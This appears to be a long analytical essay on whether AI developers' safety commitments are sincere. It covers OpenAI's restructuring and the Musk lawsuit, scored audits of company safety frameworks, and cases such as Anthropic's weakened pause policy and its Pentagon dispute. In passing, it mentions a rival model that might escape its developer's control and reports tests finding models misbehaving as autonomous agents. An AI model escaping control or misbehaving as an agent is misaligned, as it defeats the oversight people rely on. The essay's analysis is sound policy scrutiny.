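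In one proposal, Musk would have had a bare majority, and Brockman and Sutskever 11% each. An 11% stake would be worth $1 billion if the company were worth about $9 billion. Most people negotiating over such a stake would work out what it might be worth, whatever else they cared about, so we can't learn much from the question about which motive was stronger. Brockman testified that he had been considering a "fork in the road" between giving Musk control and raising capital without him. In his deposition he said that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered".

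OpenAI says the talks failed because it refused Musk's terms, which would have gone against its mission by giving one person control of AGI. Brockman's journal entry supports that explanation but adds a second reason, his own finances, which OpenAI's account omits.

Musk had reason to know about the second motive at the time. In their September 20 email, Brockman and Sutskever told him and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years "drive our decisions", and that this was wrong. People rarely admit this to someone whose money they need, so the email is some of the most credible evidence in the case. It is evidence both that money mattered to them and that they were uncomfortable about it.

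By the time of the trial, Brockman's stake was worth almost $30 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reported that Molo asked why he had not donated most of it to the nonprofit. The question was fair if Brockman's ambition was $1 billion, but the size of the stake reflects how well OpenAI did, which nobody could have counted on in 2017.

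### From capped profit to public benefit corporation

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the control of the nonprofit's board. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. Altman sent Musk a draft of the announcement, which explained that OpenAI needed billions of dollars and had not been able to raise that much as a nonprofit. Musk asked only that the announcement make clear he had no financial interest.

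OpenAI had presented its cap on investors' returns as a restraint, but later gave it up. In late 2024 it raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured to let investors own shares without a cap, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI defended its restructuring plan as advancing its core principles (OpenAI, 2025). Later that year the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest.

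Gioino describes this as the nonprofit giving up 74% of its control, but a minority owner can still control a company if it has special rights, such as the right to appoint directors. OpenAI says the foundation still controls the business.

Whether the nonprofit got a good deal financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old caps would have entitled investors and employees to the first $500 billion of payouts. If OpenAI eventually pays out $400 billion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement but gets $104 billion from its 26% stake. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $4.5 trillion but now gets $1.3 trillion. In this example, the nonprofit gets more from the stake as long as total payouts stay below about $676 billion.

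So the nonprofit loses most from the change if OpenAI succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind. In the 2019 draft, they expected success to create "orders of magnitude" more value than OpenAI would owe investors and staff, and the cap was meant to send that surplus to the public. But the foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion in January 2026. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and gave away $7.6 million, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. If the foundation spends the new money well, the public could gain far more than it did from the old charity.

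### Whether OpenAI dropped "safely"

American nonprofits must describe their mission in their annual tax returns. In early 2026 several writers reported that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its description. The return supports them, though the history is more complicated than some of the reports suggested. Willison (2026) compared every version of the description in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

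| Tax years | Openly sharing plans | "Safe AI technology" | "Safely benefits humanity" | No need for financial return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2018–21 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2022–23 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | No | No | No | No |

Gioino wrote that every earlier return had contained "safely", but in her own list of the wordings, the word appears only in the returns for 2022 and 2023. The list also has six versions, which makes five changes, not six. Her main point is right, though. Every description before 2024 mentioned safety in some form, and the latest does not.

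In its 2024 return, dated November 2025, OpenAI says its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 charter used nearly the same sentence, followed by a commitment to build safe AGI. The return's account of the year's work still refers to AI that "safely benefits humanity" and describes a new safety committee. OpenAI does not appear to be trying to remove safety from its documents.

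Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the deletion, told Fortune that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither the foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. That is a stronger argument than the deletion alone. The tax authorities can use a charity's description of its mission to judge whether it is doing what it exists to do, so a vaguer description gives them less to enforce. OpenAI's treatment of its later pledge of computing power for safety research is much better evidence of its motives than the deletion is.

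The other deletion, of the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", received less attention. OpenAI had described itself this way to the tax authorities for every year up to 2023, even though in 2019 it had created a company to earn returns for investors. The phrase had been doubtful since then, and removing it made the description more accurate.

### A verdict about timing

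Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and of enriching themselves unjustly. The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims.

Musk had three years to sue. According to Capital Brief, the jury found that he had known about the conduct he complained of as far back as 2021, but he did not sue until 2024. In October 2022, Musk messaged Altman and called OpenAI's $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch". If he had first learned of the problem then, his lawsuit would have been in time, but he had seen the plan for a for-profit company in 2019.

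The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing. They did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal duty to remain a nonprofit, whether it breached one, or whether anyone lied. The verdict therefore did not clear OpenAI of betraying its mission, and Musk was wrong to say afterwards that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

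Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge expected him to struggle, because the question of when he learned of the conduct is one of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Even if he won, he would overturn only the finding on timing, and the questions about the mission would remain unanswered.

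Those questions would be hard for Musk too. Fortune explained that he needed to show fraud, meaning that somebody lied to him when he donated. He paused his funding of OpenAI in the autumn of 2017, and a misleading statement that November could not have prompted donations he had already made.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reported that several witnesses, including the former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, also described concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Their testimony is a reason to want more than Altman's word for OpenAI's future promises. But the concerns, which led to his brief removal in 2023, are poor evidence of what he intended in 2015.

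### Drift, mixed motives and pretext

The papers offer little evidence that the nonprofit was a pretext from the beginning. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, with the technology belonging to the world. In June he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In November he planned bylaws that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Altman had reason to impress Musk, who was rich and feared AI, but the emails match what OpenAI told the public, and none of them describes a plan to convert the nonprofit later.

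Some of the first researchers also gave up a lot of money. Brockman told Musk in early 2016 that Facebook had verbally offered one of them about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000, plus some stock in Y Combinator, the startup investor that Altman ran. Accepting lower pay is evidence that the researchers were sincere, but it is weaker evidence about the co-chairs, who already had money.

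Drift explains the changes of structure well, since both followed a need for capital, as a skeptic in 2015 might have predicted. The founders turned to a for-profit within months of working out what their computers would cost, and OpenAI abandoned the cap after accepting an investment that depended on doing so. Drift under outside pressure doesn't explain everything, though, because Brockman's journal shows that by 2017 at least one founder also wanted a fortune. OpenAI therefore seems to have started sincerely, developed mixed motives within two years, and then drifted as it needed more money.

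A narrower charge of pretext remains open. Brockman and his colleagues may have let Musk believe in late 2017 that they were more committed to the nonprofit than they were. The best evidence for this is the word "correctly" in Brockman's journal entry, and a complete copy of the entry might settle the question.

Most of this evidence about private motives comes from a single journal, Brockman's. He wrote it for himself and at the time, so it avoids the faulty memories that Golden found in chief executives. But people thinking on paper try out ideas they later reject, and Brockman's notes mix his own thoughts with other people's remarks. Altman may have been more mercenary than Brockman or less so, and his emails are a worse guide to his motives because he wrote them for other people to read.

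Nobody has published a comparable journal from a founder of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. OpenAI's founders may seem unusually interested in money only because a lawsuit made their private papers public.

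## Scored audits of AI developers' safety commitments

Outsiders have read OpenAI's private papers but not its rivals', so they usually have to judge AI developers by what the companies publish. Several groups do this by scoring developers on their safety promises. A score such as 83% is less exact than it looks, because it depends heavily on how the auditors turned a loosely worded promise into something they could check.

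### How a promise becomes a score

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 had done to meet their commitments. The commitments contained few specifics to check against. Companies had agreed to "protecting children", for example, but nobody had defined what would count.

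Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the original wording. They wrote criteria for each indicator and gave a company 1 point if it met them and 0 if it did not. They accepted only documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024, such as research papers, safety policies and blog posts, and ignored leaks and news reports. A company that had published nothing relevant to an indicator got 0 for it, even if it had done the work.

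Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole group discussed every disagreement. For yes-or-no scores, 76% is only moderate agreement, since two people awarding the same share of points at random would agree about half the time.

The commitment on *model weights*, for example, was scored on three indicators, each taken from a phrase in the commitment. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model.

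| Wording of the commitment | What earned the point | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Security controls specifically for weights, not general cybersecurity | 1: described controls aimed at protecting weights | 1: described how it protects weights on its cloud service |
| "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" | A program that covers the company's models or AI services | 1: its safety policy mentioned an insider risk program | 0: published nothing specific to its Nova models |
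| "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | A limit on access to weights, not just to code or data | 0: described access controls, but not specifically for weights | 0: published nothing relevant |
| Score | | 67% | 33% |

Anthropic may well have restricted access to its weights, but it lost the point because it had not said so clearly. Companies also have a good reason not to describe their defenses in detail, as Wang and colleagues accept. Meta scored zero on this commitment, but it had little need to protect the weights of the Llama model that the researchers assessed, because it gives them away.

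### Why OpenAI got 83% and Apple got 13%

Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 4 points (13%), but it had only about five months between signing and the deadline for evidence, while the others had at least 15.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of either 17% or 23%, because Wang and colleagues give Palantir zero in their text but full marks in their table. Companies also scored poorly on encouraging outsiders to report flaws (34%).

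The companies did best on watermarking, meaning ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, with an average of 92%. But half of them made no models that produce sound or images, and the researchers gave those companies full marks automatically. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and without those four indicators its score would fall from 80% to 77%. Companies that hardly build models got no automatic marks for securing model weights, though that commitment made just as little sense for them. Treating the two cases alike would have changed several scores.

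Some of the other points were easy to get. All 16 companies earned one for describing what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to attract customers, and another for joining a government consortium on AI safety. Each of these points counts as much as the one for detecting insider threats, which hardly any company got.

A company could earn a point for a helpful step even if it was also doing something that worked against that step, so the point can give an incomplete picture. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, but Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

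Some companies had assessed themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Meta's reading has some basis, because the commitment never said the information had to be private. Salesforce credited itself for its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders to report flaws, but the researchers gave it no point because it had not said whether the program covered its AI systems.

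### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, all 16 said they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a company's policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page on the pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

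A company's failure to publish is stronger evidence of a broken promise under the Seoul commitments than under the White House ones. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to publish anything, so a company could keep the others in private. At Seoul, the companies promised to publish a framework, so any company that published none broke that promise. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the 16 companies had not fully kept it.

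Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI later scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also listed six signatories that had published none, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai.

The audit used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each scored from 0 to 100%. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider"). Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%.

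Anthropic's score of 34% means that its document contains about a third of what Stelling and colleagues would want from an industry with decades of experience, not that Anthropic kept a third of its promises. Their "peer ceiling" is a better guide to what is practical. An imaginary company that copied the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could improve a lot without inventing anything.

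G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which is a conflict of interest, but the researchers disclosed it and published their reasons for every score.

Developers may also have a legal motive for vague wording. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own safety frameworks, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will".

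### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades companies on a wider range of evidence. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and safety test results up to June 3, and sent each company a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

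The table sets these grades beside the two earlier audits. A dash means that the auditors did not assess the company.

| Company | White House commitments | Seoul framework | Index, winter 2025 | Index, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
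| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | – | – |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | – | – |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | None published | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | – | 16% | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | – | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | None published | – | F (0.33) |

The letter grades exaggerate some changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross a grade boundary. The score of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, fell enough to matter, though xAI answered the previous survey but not this one.

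The experts gave their lowest grades, none above a D+, for "existential safety", meaning preparation for the catastrophes that several of these companies warn about.

The averages can also hide a broken promise. The experts criticized Anthropic for weakening its pledge to pause development if its models became too dangerous. Yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to a B- in the new one. Both judgments could be right, since a longer and more detailed policy can contain a weaker promise, but the higher grade would have misled someone who wanted to know whether Anthropic had kept its word.

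Choosing the indicators also involves judgment. Companies get credit for completing the institute's own survey and for endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A careful developer could reasonably refuse to endorse that call.

The grades for whistleblowing show how much a company's score can depend on what it discloses. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it described its rules in the survey and scored 5.6 out of 10 for their quality, about the same as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the Future of Life Institute had accepted only published documents, Google would probably have scored much lower for the same rules. Meta scored 4.7, but the institute said Meta had undermined its policy by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company.

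### Where the audits agree and disagree

The audits agree much more about how the companies rank than about how good they are. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI 83% because they credited any step that met a minimum standard, while SaferAI gave it 33% because it compared documents with the practice of much older industries. But the two audits put the eight companies they both cover in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings).

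That agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both groups relied on what companies had published. A company that documents its work well would score well with both. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to assess frameworks.

The audits disagree most clearly about Meta and Google. SaferAI scored Meta one point higher, while the institute's experts scored Google much higher. Meta's framework describes specific threats and how the company will monitor models after release, and Google's relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google does better when auditors also consider research and testing. A one-point lead means very little when scoring depends so much on judgment, but the contrast shows that a company can write a relatively good framework and still do poorly on safety overall.

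Auditors can also weigh the same fact differently. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews dangerous models, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee and 50% for its power to challenge management. The institute's first recommendation to OpenAI was to stop leaders from overriding the group.

### How companies write about safety

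In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied companies' language instead of scoring their promises. They analyzed 75 safety-related documents from three large companies that make chatbots. They used critical discourse analysis, in which researchers interpret how wording establishes authority and makes particular arrangements seem normal.

They found that the companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users and governments, but left it unclear who would be accountable. The companies described governance mainly in terms of internal committees and called for regulation selectively. The companies also presented risks as broad and urgent, requiring constant monitoring, testing and gradual release.

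The finding about accountability is credible because Stelling and colleagues used a different method and got a similar result. Most of the frameworks they scored left unclear who would make the final decision on matters such as pausing development.

De and colleagues also argue that this language makes companies look like responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight. We can't establish this from the documents alone, because it is a claim about how regulators and the public respond to them. A sincere company would also write about its committees and tests. Without similar documents from other businesses, such as airlines or drug companies, we can't tell whether AI developers are unusually evasive.

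The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute said that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI reassure the public about safety in ways that don't match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. Anyone can check this by comparing the leaders' speeches with lobbying records.

### Scores as evidence of motive

A high score mainly shows that a company can do what auditors look for and is willing to publish it. In the White House audit, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself earned up to two points, which accounts for at most 7 percentage points of the gap. The forum also publishes guidance that helps members meet voluntary commitments, and a large policy team can follow it whatever the company's leaders privately want. Apple came last despite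 its wealth, so money alone does not secure a high score.

The audits also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The first companies to sign the White House commitments averaged 69%, and the second group averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fit the commitments better.

Mistral and Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, have an average summer score of 0.61 on the Index, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed, average 0.67. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the result fits the studies of unmonitored pledges in other industries.

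Auditors would learn more about motive from commitments that an insincere company would be less likely to make. Stelling and colleagues checked for one such commitment, to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All 12 companies scored zero, so the criterion could not distinguish sincere companies from insincere ones.

Testing the models themselves avoids relying on companies' documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Such tests are better evidence of whether safety work succeeds, but they don't settle a company's motives, because a well-meaning company can still build a model that misbehaves.

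Auditors with access to a company's staff and records could check whether the company does what its documents describe. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor to meet a government deadline reveals little about a company's motives, but the auditor's findings might reveal more.

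## What AI developers did when safety promises became costly

Auditors learn much more about a promise when keeping it becomes expensive than they can by scoring it on the day a company publishes it. Several AI developers have now had to decide whether to keep an expensive promise. It helps to compare each decision with what a purely commercial firm would have done, meaning one that gives up profit only to protect its reputation, keep its staff or avoid legal trouble.

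### Google's pledge on weapons

In June 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a list of AI applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". He added that Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

Google made the pledge after thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used Google's AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The Intercept published internal emails in which staff expected the work to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. Google decided not to renew the contract. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said the work might conflict with its principles, but also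 that it lacked some of the required certifications, so it may have been unlikely to win the contract anyway.

Google removed the list in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to work together on national security, among other things. Human Rights Watch objected that Google was abandoning its own red lines, and said the removal showed why voluntary principles can't replace law.

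A purely commercial firm could have done all of this. In 2018 Google risked losing engineers who were worth more to it than Project Maven. By 2025 military customers were more valuable, and Google's employees had less power to object. That December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. The platform is office software, not a weapon, so it doesn't show that Google has done what it once ruled out. But Google kept the pledge while it was useful and dropped it when it became a handicap, so the pledge is weak evidence of principle.

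### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20 units over four years, or an average of 5 a year. If OpenAI later had 1,000 units to use in a single year, the team's 5 units would be only 0.5% of them.

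Even so, OpenAI reportedly did not keep the promise. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for processors, according to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. Leike resigned that month, writing that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

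Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That summer he restated the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". Those efforts could include work that any company selling a chatbot has to do, such as stopping it from giving dangerous advice. He gave no figures that outsiders could check.

The four years don't end until July 2027, so OpenAI could argue it still has time, but the team that was supposed to get the computing power no longer exists. A purely commercial firm would also have found the announcement useful for recruiting and favored its products when processors ran short. That doesn't make the pledge a pretext, because Sutskever and Leike plainly meant it, but other people at OpenAI decided who got the processors.

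### OpenAI's exception for a careless rival

OpenAI's first safety framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the other developer. It also said it would check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

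OpenAI reasoned that a safeguard achieves less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This argument is sound for some risks, such as instructions for making a weapon, but less so for others. For example, if a rival's model might escape its developer's control, a second uncontrolled model adds to the danger.

Critics worried that the least careful company would set the standard for everyone. Safeguards could be "more protective" than those of a rival that had none and still be weak, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the overall risk had increased. A purely commercial firm would want this exception, but it might not have promised to announce using it, because doing so invites bad publicity.

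### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment to a concrete framework" that would evolve. The policy set AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic said the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

Anthropic gave up a smaller promise first. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) by the time its models reached the level below. It had made a related commitment in 2023, to write the ASL-4 safeguards before it reached ASL-3. It began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and nine months later its higher levels were still "largely undefined".

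The larger change came on February 24, 2026. Until then, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

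| Situation | Policy of May 2025 | Policy of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready | Anthropic uses equally strong interim measures. If it can't, it withdraws the model or deletes its weights. It also pauses training of equally capable models until ASL-3 security is ready | Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, but has no general duty to pause |
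| A model could double the pace of AI progress | Anthropic must have security that protects the weights from hostile states | Anthropic will run ambitious security research projects. It recommends protection against hostile states to the whole industry |
| A close rival is careless | Anthropic might lower its requirements, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic makes no commitment to delay |
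| Anthropic has a clear lead | The usual requirements apply | Anthropic delays until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All its close rivals have strong safeguards | The usual requirements apply | Anthropic delays until its own are at least as good |
| Outsiders review its work | They check about once a year whether it followed its procedures | They also review its reasoning about risk, but Anthropic must arrange this only for highly capable models whose public risk report omits important information |

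Pausing was the rule under Anthropic's old policy, but a footnote allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Under the new policy, Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, or strong evidence that everyone who is close is being careful. It has therefore not promised to delay in a tight race with a reckless competitor, which is when a pause would put it at the greatest disadvantage.

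Anthropic gave several reasons. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed the quick tests, but slower studies remained ambiguous. It also said the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Anthropic (2026) added that some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone, citing the research institute RAND's view that the strongest security standard is "currently not possible". It also argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" as well as the lack of regulation.

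These are serious reasons, but Anthropic gave up the promise before keeping it required a sacrifice. It wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" and that it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost. It could have waited and used the footnote if a careless rival appeared. On the other hand, a company that expects to break a promise is more honest if it says so early. Anthropic points out that it could have defined ASL-4 loosely enough to always comply, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit.

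Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business. Anthropic can reply that it always said the policy would evolve. But some employees had told critics that the policy bound the company, and a promise isn't binding if the company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

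The new policy is stricter in a few ways. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and why it thinks those risks are justified. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on safety, must both approve. Anthropic later gave the trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and clarified in April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic already had that freedom, as any company does, and it does not replace a commitment to pause.

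A purely commercial firm would also have removed the commitment to pause, but it would have had less reason to add the reports, which critics and competitors can use against it. By the updating rule, the change should lower our confidence that Anthropic would sacrifice a lot for safety, but less than if it had secretly abandoned the promise.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

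Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on February 24, the day Anthropic published its weaker safety policy, and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in Pentagon systems was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

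The $200 million contract was small, about 1% of the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives as Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The blacklisting cost much more. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is suing, so it has reason to give a high figure, but the loss was probably large because Hegseth also told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

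Anthropic said that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first objection applies only to current technology, so Anthropic could drop it without contradicting itself once AI becomes reliable enough. Hegseth and President Trump accused the company of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. They also argued that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an operation.

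The courts have disagreed because Hegseth made his two designations under different laws. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, calling it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). She found no credible threat behind it (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*). She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But on September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems.

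On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

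A purely commercial firm would probably have accepted Hegseth's terms, or at least settled once the losses began. xAI agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Altman said the agreement included limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but critics thought the wording relied too much on existing law. OpenAI tightened the surveillance terms a few days later.

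Anthropic's continued refusal is the best evidence so far that an AI developer will accept a large loss to keep a promise of restraint. Refusing did have some benefits, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps that weekend and giving in might have driven away staff. Anthropic may also have thought at first that Hegseth was bluffing. But it has kept to its position for nine months since the designation, while preparing to sell shares, and favorable publicity is unlikely to make up for the loss.

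Anthropic's decision to keep its military limits is not direct evidence that it would pause for safety. Losing the Pentagon as a customer doesn't stop Anthropic from building the most capable models, but a long pause would. A company that sincerely believed it had to stay at the frontier to do any good could keep its military limits and drop its commitment to pause in the same week.

### Models held back

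Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world. Anthropic released Claude the following March. Waiting turned out to be very expensive, but when Anthropic made the decision, nobody knew how popular a chatbot would be. The decision is therefore good evidence that Anthropic was cautious, but weaker evidence that it knowingly gave up a lot of money.

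Google also had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because of worries about false and offensive answers. Google had a commercial reason to wait as well, since an unreliable chatbot could damage its search business. Within months of ChatGPT's launch, it released Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. The technology had not become much more reliable by then, but waiting had become a greater risk to Google's business.

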